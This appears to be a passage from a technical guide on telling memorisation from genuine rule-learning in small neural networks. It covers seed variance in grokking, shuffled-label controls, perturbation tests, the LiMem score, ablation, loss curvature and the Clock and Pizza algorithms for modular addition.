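Ootani reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27%, so the row with that rate must include more runs. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the rate, and Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

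The success rate also depended on coverage, the share of all possible inputs that were in the training set. On a harder task, the network had to compute a × b + c × d from four digits and give the last digit of the result. In a first set of runs, five at each coverage level, none succeeded at 10%, three succeeded at 20%, and all five succeeded at 40%. When the answer was the remainder after dividing by 7, which has seven possible values, all three runs succeeded at 10%. In general, tasks with more possible answers needed more coverage, though there were exceptions close to the threshold.

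These early runs also show that comparisons based on only a few runs can easily be misleading. At 20% coverage, a different formula, (a + b) × (c + d), looked harder than the first because it succeeded in none of three runs, while the first succeeded in three of five. With ten seeds each, (a + b) × (c + d) succeeded three times and the first formula four times.

Even the seed doesn't fully determine a run. Ootani repeated 300 runs with four processor threads instead of one, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. This changed the outcome for 49 seeds. One run's best accuracy went from 25% to 100%, and another's from 80% to 0%. But the total number of successes only changed from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes, with totals of 86 and 85 successes.

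Ootani lists three dramatic conclusions from the project's early runs that later proved wrong: that the thread count affects the success rate, that graphics processors suppress grokking, and that one task was too hard for the network. He attributes all three to too few seeds. That explanation fits the first two effects, which disappeared in larger paired comparisons. But the network failed to learn the third task with all ten seeds at about 8% coverage and learned it at 40%, so the mistake came from the settings, and more seeds would not have corrected it.

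This single-author preprint covers one pretrained network, so its success rates and thresholds may not apply to others. The effect of rounding may also be weaker in larger networks.

### Shuffled answers as a control

For most toy tasks, the simplest control is to shuffle the answers among the training inputs. The experimenter then trains a network with the same settings for the same time, and scores it on the held-out inputs against their true answers. Shuffling doesn't change how often each answer appears, so the control score includes anything a network can gain by favouring common answers.

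The control run's training score is useful too. If a network fits the real answers but can't fit shuffled ones under the same settings, it must be using some regularity in the real ones, which could be the rule or a shortcut. If it fits both, as the image networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did, the training score doesn't show whether it learned a regularity or memorised the real answers.

With very few examples, shuffled answers can still follow a rule by chance. Chan's six three-bit strings have three "yes" and three "no" answers, which can be arranged in only 20 ways. One arrangement is the original, and another is its reverse, with every "yes" and "no" swapped, which still follows parity. On average, one control run in ten would therefore have a parity rule to learn. An experimenter can avoid this by using a new shuffle for each run and discarding any arrangement that fits the rule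 or its reverse.

### Agreement between seeds

A researcher can also compare how networks trained with different seeds respond to new inputs, even without knowing the right answers. The networks should agree if they have all learned the same rule, but often disagree if each has stored the training examples and responds arbitrarily to anything else.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image networks on the same data with different seeds, and measured how often the two networks in each pair gave different answers to new images. The networks' test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times this disagreement rate.

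"Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement" proves that the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the runs are calibrated, meaning that an answer given by 80% of runs is right 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of runs label an image "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the runs are calibrated, there is a 0.8 probability that "cat" is right and 20% of runs are wrong. There is a 0.2 probability that "dog" is right and 80% of runs are wrong. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

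Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when the estimate matters most. Comparing the runs requires no labels, but using their disagreement to estimate the error rate assumes good calibration, and checking that on a new dataset does require labels.

An October 2026 experiment by Attri and Guth shows the difference between memorising and generalising more clearly. They trained one group of 20 networks on real labels and another 20 on a single set of random labels, and the networks within each group differed only in their starting weights. On new images, the real-label networks mostly agreed, while the random-label networks disagreed. As training went on, the random-label networks became more confident on new images but disagreed more with one another. They still disagreed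 slightly less than if each had picked its preferred class independently, so their answers were weakly related.

In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained networks on 113-hour clock-face addition, with 16 seeds per setting. When 40% of the pairs were in the training set, two networks gave the same answer to 2.3% of the held-out pairs before grokking and to all of them afterwards, when every network was completely accurate and so had to agree. Opus and Lu say their main analysis, which compared the networks' weights, was invalid, but this didn't affect the comparison of answers.

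All 16 networks succeeded at that training size, 11 succeeded with 30% of the pairs, and none did with 25%. None of the 16 control networks trained on random labels succeeded. The training sets of different sizes also came from different random splits, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

Mean agreement, like mean accuracy, can hide a mixture, so it is better to look at each pair of networks individually. With 11 successes in 16 runs, 55 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two successful networks. If successful networks always agree and all other pairs never do, the mean agreement is 46%, although every pair scores either 0% or 100%.

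### Why agreement can mislead

Networks trained from different seeds can agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. In the 81-pair addition task, networks that output whichever number is further from zero would agree on all 64 held-out pairs and be wrong on every one. Networks that store the 17 training answers and output 0 for everything else would also agree on every pair. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the networks have learned the intended rule.

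Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained each type of network with 100 seeds. In one task, the only training example was a row of identical symbols paired with an output row of the same length. A network could learn either to match the length of its input or to give the same output every time. For training lengths from 10 to 40, over 90% of the convolutional networks (which combine neighbouring symbols) and over 97% of the transformers gave the stored output for every test input. With a training length of 40, at least 99% of the recurrent networks matched the input's length instead. Seeds therefore agreed almost perfectly both when the networks had stored an output and when they had learned a rule.

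Another task had four training examples, such as aaaabaaaa with the answer b. The examples fit two rules, giving the middle symbol or giving the fifth, because the fifth symbol in a row of nine is the middle one. On rows of other lengths, all 100 convolutional networks gave the fifth symbol. Among the transformers, 69% gave the middle symbol every time, and none consistently gave the fifth. The examples didn't favour either rule, so the convolutional networks agreed because of their design.

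Training a second type of network can reveal this kind of tendency, because a network with a different design may learn a different solution. This won't help if both designs tend to learn the same shortcut, so the experimenter still needs test inputs on which the shortcut and the rule give different outputs.

### A minimum set of runs

Repeating a tiny experiment is cheap. A representative run of Ootani's network took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor, so even 400 runs would take about seven and a half hours one after another. For a network of that size, this is a reasonable minimum:

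| Runs | Data and network | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | real answers, a new seed each time | how often training leads to each solution |
| 20 | answers shuffled afresh for each run | the score without a rule, and whether the network can memorise the set |
| 1 | weights set by hand, or hidden units trained to follow the rule | whether the network can represent the rule |
| 10 | real answers, a different type of network | whether agreement depends on the design |

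If none of the first 20 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula as for small test sets. To claim that success is rarer than 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 failures in a row. More training data and several strengths of weight decay are also worth trying before claiming that the network can't learn the rule at all.

The experimenter should choose the score that counts as success before looking at the results. They should then report the number of runs, including any abandoned ones, and plot all the scores next to those of the controls. They should give the share of successful runs separately from the mean score of those runs. They should also state whether each score comes from the end of training or the best point during it, what the seed changed, and which processor and how many threads they used.

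To compare two settings, the experimenter should run both with the same seeds and count how many seeds go from failure to success and how many go from success to failure. In Ootani's thread experiment, the counts were 28 and 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

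## Changing one part of an input at a time

Repeated runs and control runs show how often training produces a network that answers new inputs correctly, but not what a particular network's answers depend on. To find that out, an experimenter can take an input the network gets right, change one part of it and check whether the answer changes as the rule requires. This is a perturbation test, and it has five steps:

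1. Choose a training input that the network answers correctly.
2. Change one component and leave the rest as it was.
3. Discard the changed input if it is also in the training set, because a lookup table would get it right too.
4. Work out two answers: the one the rule gives for the changed input, and the old one, which the network learned for the original.
5. Run the network and record whether it gives the rule's answer, the old answer or neither.

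In the 81-pair addition task, for example, changing (3, 0) to (3, 2) makes the rule's answer 5, while the old answer is 3.

### Three kinds of change

In the strings of thirty digits where only the first three matter, flipping one of those three should change the answer, but flipping any of the other 27 should not. Swapping the two numbers in an addition should not change the answer either.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how two kinds of change to a question should reveal whether a language model recalls a memorised answer or works it out. A model that recalls the answer may repeat it after a small edit that changes the question's meaning, and may fail after a paraphrase that doesn't. A model that works out the answer should adjust it to fit the edit and keep it the same after the paraphrase.

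A small network that has only memorised its training examples can still pass the half of this test that changes irrelevant digits. Suppose a lookup network has one hidden unit for each of 1,200 random thirty-digit strings, with a threshold of 20 instead of the strict 29. A unit's total is 30 for its own string and 28 after one digit is flipped, so its output only drops from 10 to 8. Other stored strings are rarely close enough to interfere, so the network nearly always gives the same answer as before, whichever digit changes. That answer is right for the 27 irrelevant digits and wrong for the three that matter. Pooling all 30 changes would give this network a score of about 90%, so the two kinds of change need separate scores.

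The third kind of test input is a conflict item, for which the rule and the nearest training example give different answers. Changing an input so that its right answer changes doesn't always produce a conflict item. Suppose the task is to give the larger of two numbers, and the training set contains (3, 2) and (4, 1). Changing (3, 2) to (4, 2) raises the right answer from 3 to 4, but a network could also get 4 by copying the answer for (4, 1). So the experimenter has to compare the changed input with the whole training set, not just the original input.

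The green circle in the partial-exposure test is a mild conflict item, because it shares its colour with the examples of one label and its shape with the examples of the other. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers followed the rule on this test when they had learned the examples during training, but compared all the features when they received the examples as part of the input. Earlier training on sequences that required a rule could overcome the tendency to compare all the features. A result from one version of the test therefore doesn't carry over to the other, even for the same type of network.

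### Three rates to report

For the changes that should alter the answer, the experimenter reports three rates:

- agreement with the rule, the share of changed inputs that get the rule's answer
- persistence, the share that get the old answer
- neither, the share that get something else.

When the rule gives the same answer before and after a change, we can't tell whether a network is following the rule or just repeating its old answer. Those changes need a separate accuracy score.

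Each of the 17 training pairs in the addition task has 16 possible one-part changes, eight for each number, which makes 272 in total. Changing the 3 in (3, 0) gives another training pair, because the second number is still 0, while changing the 0 gives a held-out pair. The same is true of all 16 training pairs that contain a single 0, so they contribute 128 changes of each type. All 16 changes to (0, 0) give training pairs, which brings the number of changes that give training pairs to 144.

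These 144 changes can't show whether the network learned the rule, since pure lookup gets them all right. The other 128 reach each of the 64 held-out pairs twice. For example, (3, 2) comes from both (3, 0) and (0, 2). Under the rule, the answer always changes, because the change adds a nonzero number to the sum. The table gives the rates for the four functions that fit the training set, and for a kernel model with a test slope of two-thirds whose answers are rounded to whole numbers.

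| What the network computes | Agreement with the rule | Persistence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| the stored answer, or 0 for anything else | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% |
| whichever number lies further from zero | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| a + b + a × b | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| two-thirds of a + b, rounded | 31% | 16% | 53% |

The pure lookup table never keeps the old answer, so low persistence doesn't rule out storage. A shortcut that stores no pairs has the highest persistence. Copying the answer of either overlapping training pair at random would give the same average rates as this shortcut, so the experimenter needs the individual answers to tell the two apart.

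A model can also repeat the old answer once by coincidence. When (2, 0) changes to (2, 1), the right answer is 3, and the kernel model outputs two-thirds of that, which is the old answer, 2. For numerical answers, measuring how far the output has moved from the old answer towards the right one is more informative. From (3, 0) to (3, 2), the kernel model's output goes from 3 to 3.33 and the right answer is 5, so it moves 17% of the way. From (3, 0) to (3, −2), its output goes from 3 to 0.67 and the right answer is 1, so it moves 117% of the way. The average over all 128 changes is 67%, the same as the test slope.

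The 128 changes produce only 64 different inputs, and the network always gives the same output for the same input. The changes should therefore count as 64 results when estimating uncertainty.

### Running the test on the parity networks

There are 18 ways to flip one bit in the six training strings for three-bit parity. Fourteen of them produce another training string. The other four produce strings outside the training set, turning 010 and 100 into 110, and 011 and 101 into 111. Flipping one bit always changes the right answer, so all four are informative. The table shows the results for the hand-built networks.

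| Network | Rule's answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup, threshold 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| lookup, threshold 2, with "no" coded as 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| lookup, threshold 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| counting network | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All three lookup networks store the same six answers, but only the one with the lower threshold repeats the answers of neighbouring strings. The two old answers in the second row come from that network's default answer, "no".

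Changing two bits at once should not change the answer, and six such changes produce one of the unseen strings. The counting network gets all six right, while the lookup network with the lower threshold wrongly changes its answer every time. The lookup network also keeps its answer when it should change it.

In a yes/no task like this, if a change should flip the answer, any wrong answer is the same as the old one. High persistence may therefore reflect a fixed default instead of a stored answer. An experimenter can check by scoring the examples whose original answer was "yes" separately from those whose original answer was "no". A network that outputs "no" for every new input will appear to follow the rule perfectly on the first group and to keep every old answer on the second.

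### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of test into a single score. It uses puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by a different Xie, gives an example. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Zoey must be a knave whether Oliver's statement is true or false. Her statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight. Reversing the order of the two statements does not change the answer. But if Zoey instead says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight", her statement must still be false, so Oliver is a knave. A model that repeats the old answer would be right about Zoey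 but wrong about Oliver.

The local inconsistency-based memorisation score, or LiMem, is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. If T is the number of puzzles, C the number solved and K the number still solved after the change, the score is

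(C/T) × (1 − K/C) = (C − K)/T.

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 400 of those after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.44, and its score is (900 − 400)/1,000 = 0.5.

The score cannot exceed the accuracy, so a model that solves few puzzles always has a low score. The researchers therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high. Guessing also raises the score. In a yes/no task, a model that guesses at random solves half the original puzzles and half of the changed versions of those it solved, for a score of 0.25.

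On the addition task, suppose each training pair except (0, 0) is changed once, at random, to a held-out pair. The expected LiMem score is then 0 for the rule and 0.875 for lookup with a default of 0. The shortcut "whichever number lies further from zero" scores 1, the maximum, although it stores no pairs. So LiMem measures how often correct answers become wrong under small changes, and storing pairs is only one possible cause.

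### What researchers have found with altered puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing a puzzle's logic generally produced higher scores than changing its wording. The models were also less consistent under small changes to training puzzles they had solved than to test puzzles they had solved. The test puzzles are a useful control because general difficulty with changed puzzles should affect both groups.

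The score can rise while a model becomes more reliable. As Llama3-8B trained, its score went up, but the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change went down. For example, a model might first solve 300 of 1,000 puzzles and fail the changed versions of 200 of them, then later solve 950 and fail the changed versions of 500. Its score rises from 0.2 (200/1,000) to 0.5 (500/1,000), while the share of solved puzzles that it fails after a change falls from 67% to 53%. Reporting accuracy and the consistency ratio next to the score keeps readers from mistaking a higher score for lower reliability.

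In *Logic-RL*, the score depended on the training method. Training a model on its own correct solutions quickly raised its score on the training puzzles but only slightly improved its accuracy on new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, led to higher accuracy on new puzzles, while the score rose little and sometimes fell.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also examines models' wrong answers, which LiMem doesn't record. It introduces 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with details changed so that the right answer is different. The eleven models tested, all released by mid-2025, were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. They often repeated the original puzzle's standard solution, but they also failed in other ways, such as overcomplicating easy questions.

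The old answer is stronger evidence of recall when the experimenter has measured memorisation separately. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured it by giving nine language models part of a riddle's text and testing how well they could complete it. Models that had memorised a riddle more fully were more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve an altered version with no trick in it. Memorisation didn't fully explain the results. The models treated about half of the altered riddles as if they needed a clever answer, and the researchers suggest that the riddle format alone can trigger this.

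*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gives a similar caution about puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. A model that still gives the published answer after the clues have changed may have memorised that answer, or it may be following patterns from widely used languages. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Symmetry and identity in group tasks

A mathematical group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into another element of the set, subject to a few conditions. Clock-face addition is an example. Every group has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as 0 does in addition. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on several groups and used these properties to test what the networks had learned.

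The researchers checked whether a network was right on every pair containing the identity. On a clock face with 100 hours, the identity is 0, and it appears in 199 of the 10,000 pairs. A network that had learned "0 changes nothing" should get these pairs right early, but accuracy on them closely followed overall accuracy throughout training. The researchers found no sign that the networks treated the identity as special. They suggest that such a rule brings little benefit because it helps with so few pairs.

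They also left some elements out of training and found that no network reliably combined them with the identity. This failure is less informative, because each element had its own input unit or symbol, and those for the missing elements were untrained.

In the 81-pair addition task, the identity check is useless. The pairs that contain 0 are the training set, so every network that fits the training set passes.

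The second check was whether networks give the same answer for both orders of a pair, such as 30 + 45 and 45 + 30. A pair passes even if the answer is wrong, and Kvinge and colleagues call the share of pairs that pass "symmetric consistency". A lookup table with the right answer for every pair would also score 100%, so they compared this score with how often a network gives the same answer to any two pairs whose right answers are equal. In five transformers trained on the 100-hour clock face, symmetric consistency dropped by a smaller amount early in training than this broader measure did, and it recovered sooner. For pairs containing an element missing from training, symmetric consistency stayed low but above the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers describe each result as fairly weak evidence and conclude that the networks learned some notion of symmetry, but not a robust one.

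Symmetry also doesn't rule out memorisation. If a network stores each pair without regard to order, it can answer 45 + 30 by looking up 30 + 45. These transformers trained on 80% of all pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, about 79% of the test pairs would appear in reversed order in the training set, and such a lookup would get them right. An experimenter can prevent this by holding out both orders of each test pair.

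In the 81-pair task, swapping the two numbers in a training pair always gives another training pair, so the check has to use held-out pairs. Even then, it does little to distinguish between possible solutions, because a lookup table that returns 0 for unseen pairs, a + b, and a + b + a × b each give the same answer for both orders.

### How the test can mislead

A network can fail on a changed input because the input is unusual in a way unrelated to the rule. Xie, Huang and colleagues saw this when they redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and the memorisation score for Llama3-8B reached about 0.8. They suggest that the models were biased towards treating knights as truthful, which is a prior association rather than a stored puzzle answer. The same problem arises in a toy network if the change switches on an input unit that was never active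 in training.

One remedy is a control that changes the input without changing the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a control for programming tasks in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. When they changed one piece of logic in each task, accuracy on the harder of two benchmarks fell by an average of 46% in relative terms. When they only reworded the tasks, it fell by 5%. The change in wording therefore explains little of the drop, though they point out that the models might still be poor at adapting to changed tasks in general.

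Their main score multiplies the drop in accuracy by the similarity between the new program and the old solution, so it is high only when a model fails and its program resembles the old one. They calculate it only for models that solve at least 10% of the original tasks and at least 50 tasks, because a relative drop from a very low starting point is mostly noise. Further training on example solutions raised this score even on tasks left out of that training, so a model can produce something close to an old solution without having just trained on it.

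*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) alters well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. As another control, it rewrites 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic and answer. If a model fails the altered puzzle but solves the rewritten one, the familiar text probably caused the failure. For a toy network, the experimenter could compare accuracy on held-out inputs that are close to a training example with accuracy on those that are far from all of them. If the network does worse on the close ones, stored answers may be interfering.

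If the changes are very small, a network that has only memorised its training examples can appear to have learned the rule. Suppose an experimenter tests the addition network only by changing a 0 to 1 or −1, and counts any answer within 1 of the true sum as correct. A network that always repeats its answer to the original input would score 100%. With larger changes and a stricter margin, those repeated answers would be marked wrong.

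A network that follows the rule can also fail when the correct answer is outside the range of the training answers. In the addition task, the training answers run from −4 to 4, but 20 of the 64 held-out pairs have sums outside that range. If the network has a separate output unit for each possible sum, training never taught it to switch on the units for those sums. It could add correctly for every sum within the training range and still score only 44 out of 64, or 69%. The experimenter should report results inside and outside the training range separately.

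The counting network for parity is a harder case. Without its third unit, C, which is never active in training, it answers "no" to both 110 and 111. It therefore agrees with the rule twice and gives the old answer twice. The lookup network with "no" coded as 0 does the same, and the two networks give the same yes/no answer on all eight possible strings, so changing the input cannot distinguish them. They differ in their hidden units, which only the counting network shares between strings.

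## Looking inside the network

Looking inside a network can show what it has learned when its outputs cannot, as with the two parity networks, whose outputs match however the input is changed. This matters even more when the training set contains every possible input, because no unseen inputs remain for testing, and a complete lookup table and a general rule both score 100%.

The quickest method is to switch off parts of the network and see which answers change. Working out the whole mechanism from the weights takes much longer. Once an experimenter has some idea of how the mechanism works, a good way to test that idea is to copy an internal value from one run into another.

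### A table of broken answers

Ablation means switching off part of a trained network. The experimenter sets one hidden unit's output to zero, runs every training example, notes which answers become wrong, then restores the unit and moves on to the next.

Of the two parity networks, the lookup network codes "no" as 0 and counts any output above 0.5 as "yes". The counting network has units A and B but not C, so its output is −1 + 2A − 4B.

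| Unit switched off | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup, unit for 001 | | wrong | | | | |
| lookup, unit for 010 | | | wrong | | | |
| lookup, unit for 100 | | | | | wrong | |
| lookup, unit for 000, 011 or 101 | | | | | | |
| counting, unit A | | wrong | wrong | | wrong | |
| counting, unit B | | | | wrong | | wrong |

Many units that each break one answer when removed suggest lookup, while a few units that each break several suggest shared parts. Removing the units for 000, 011 and 101 breaks nothing, because the lookup network outputs "no" by default, which is the correct answer for those inputs. An empty row can therefore mean either that the unit does nothing or that the network's default answer is already right.

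The replacement value also matters. Some researchers set a unit to its average output instead of zero. Unit A's average over the six training strings is 7/6, and fixing it at that value makes the network fail only on 000, so a shared unit looks as if it serves a single example. The table is worth making both ways.

Copies of a unit cause a more serious problem. Suppose the lookup network has two copies of each unit, both with the original output weight. Switching off one copy lowers the output for a stored "yes" string from 2 to 1, which still counts as "yes", so every row of the table is empty even though the network only stores strings. Switching off units two at a time reveals the storage. This is practical in a small network, since 24 hidden units make only 276 pairs.

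Even widespread shared damage doesn't prove that the network has learned a rule, since the network that Boris the Brave trained on random bits also shared its hidden units between entries. If the ablation tables from the control runs on shuffled answers look the same as those from the networks trained on real answers, the pattern of damage isn't evidence of a rule.

### What ablation showed in larger networks

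Researchers first used ablation to study memorisation in image networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, shuffled some or all of the training labels, which forced the networks to memorise. They then switched off more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on the real ones.

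The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, with 192 networks and 96 combinations of training settings, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network that memorises needs more of its units, so a unit picked at random is more likely to matter. Their argument assumes that a network that learns a general rule has units to spare, which a toy network may not have. In the parity table, switching off a random unit breaks an average of 0.5 answers in the lookup network and 2.5 in the counting network, the reverse of the result for the image networks. For a very small network, it is therefore more informative to look at which answers break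 together than at how many break.

They also tested dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step. Networks trained on random labels with dropout withstood ablation up to about the share of units dropped in training, then got worse quickly. Dropout can lead a memorising network to store just enough copies of the same information to withstand that much ablation, so an ablation test on a network trained with dropout should switch off a larger share of units than training did.

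A unit's activity alone can also be a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, how strongly a unit preferred one class was almost unrelated to how much removing it hurt performance (a correlation of 0.095). The unit for 000 in the parity network is an extreme case because it responds to exactly one string but has no effect on any answer.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, started from individual examples instead of units. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, so the network had to memorise them. For 1,000 of these images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones, they found the unit that mattered most to that image and least to the rest, switched it off, and repeated this until the network's answer changed. In most layers, a "unit" was a whole channel, which applies the same weights across the picture.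 Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 units for a wrongly labelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the units for a wrongly labelled image also did less harm to the network's other answers.

These units were spread across many layers, whereas earlier researchers had located memorisation in the last few. Changing an answer usually required switching off several units, so a table of the effects of switching off one unit at a time would miss much of the memorisation.

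Part of the difference between 5.1 and 15.7 may instead come from the wrong labels. A wrongly labelled picture of a dog still has the features of a dog, so the rest of the network pushes the answer towards "dog", and removing a few units may be enough to change it. In a toy task with correct labels, the rule and the stored answer agree on the training examples, so changing the answer on a stored example may require removing more units.

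Maini and colleagues also developed a way to control where a network stores memorised examples. They kept some units active for all examples and gave each example a few extra units that were active only when that example came up in training. Switching off all the extra units after training reduced accuracy on wrongly labelled photographs from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new photographs rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. An experimenter could train a toy network this way to check the ablation test itself, which should find the memorised examples in the extra units.

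### Curvature of the loss

Ablation removes a unit completely. A less drastic method is to change the weights slightly and measure how much the loss changes. Any combination of small weight changes defines a direction, and the loss has high curvature in that direction if it rises steeply on both sides of the trained weights.

Earlier work had found that curvature is high around memorised examples, because a small change to the weights can destroy a stored answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found the opposite when they averaged curvature over many examples. Suppose that 100 stored examples each depend on their own direction, which has a curvature of 50 for that example and 0 for the other 99. The average curvature in each of those directions is 0.5. A shared direction with a curvature of only 5 for every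 example has an average of 5. Shared directions therefore have high average curvature, while the directions used to store single examples are relatively flat.

The researchers, at the AI company Goodfire, tested this by removing the flat directions from a few layers of trained networks. One was an image network trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Before the edit, it gave the wrong label from training for 81.6% of the mislabelled images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5%, and it gave the true label, which it was never given for these images, for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%.

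They also edited a language model with seven billion weights. The share of memorised passages it reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, but its predictions of ordinary text got somewhat worse. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest directions of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model.

The edit harmed arithmetic as well. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning but only 66–74% on mathematics tests. In one word problem it wrote out the same correct reasoning as before, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorised its sums or used a precise mechanism that few other tasks need. Low average curvature shows that a direction matters for few of the examples in the sample, but the model could have either memorised those examples or learned a rule that applies only to them.

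The researchers had to approximate the curvature because their models were so large. Toy networks don't need the approximation. The clock-face network has 3,216 weights, so its full table of curvatures has about 10 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

### Working out the rule from the weights

Ablation shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. To find that out, researchers have to reverse-engineer the network, working out the steps of its calculation from its weights and activity. In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 110 + 5 = 2. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

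The network uses trigonometry, in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
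4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high moves 14 × 8 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

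Several kinds of evidence support this description. The weights that read in the numbers form waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the network makes real use of five of them. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. The sines and cosines of the combined angle explain 93–98% of the variation in the signals that the final layer reads from the hidden units.

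Ablation then confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. If the waves had been a side effect of some other method, the network should have done worse when the rest was removed.

### Tracking storage and the rule separately

Knowing the mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to go back through the training run and measure the rule and the storage separately. They defined two new losses:

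- The restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that comes from the five frequencies. It is low if the trigonometric rule can produce the right answers without help.
- The excluded loss removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. The researchers measured it on the training pairs, where it is low if the network can answer them without the rule.

| Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss on new pairs |
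|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorises its training pairs. In the second, it relies increasingly on the rule, even for pairs it has memorised, but its loss on new pairs hardly changes. In the last, weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers, which had been interfering with the network's answers to new pairs. The sudden improvement in grokking therefore comes after the network has built most of the rule, and for a long time before that improvement the network contains both the rule and the memorised answers.

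An experimenter has to reverse-engineer a successful network before calculating these losses, because the five frequencies come from the end of the run. A network that never learns the rule has no such frequencies to keep or remove. The excluded loss also relies on memorised examples being stored across many frequencies, so that removing five barely affects them. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the two losses are specific to small networks on this task.

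### One task, two algorithms?

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks can learn a second method for the same task. It calls the earlier trigonometric method the Clock, because that method adds angles as a clock hand does. The second method, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

This works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All three are on the line from 2 to 8, so that line identifies the sum 4. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre of the clock.

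A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because a pair that is opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network trained on a 59-hour clock. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8% of the pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

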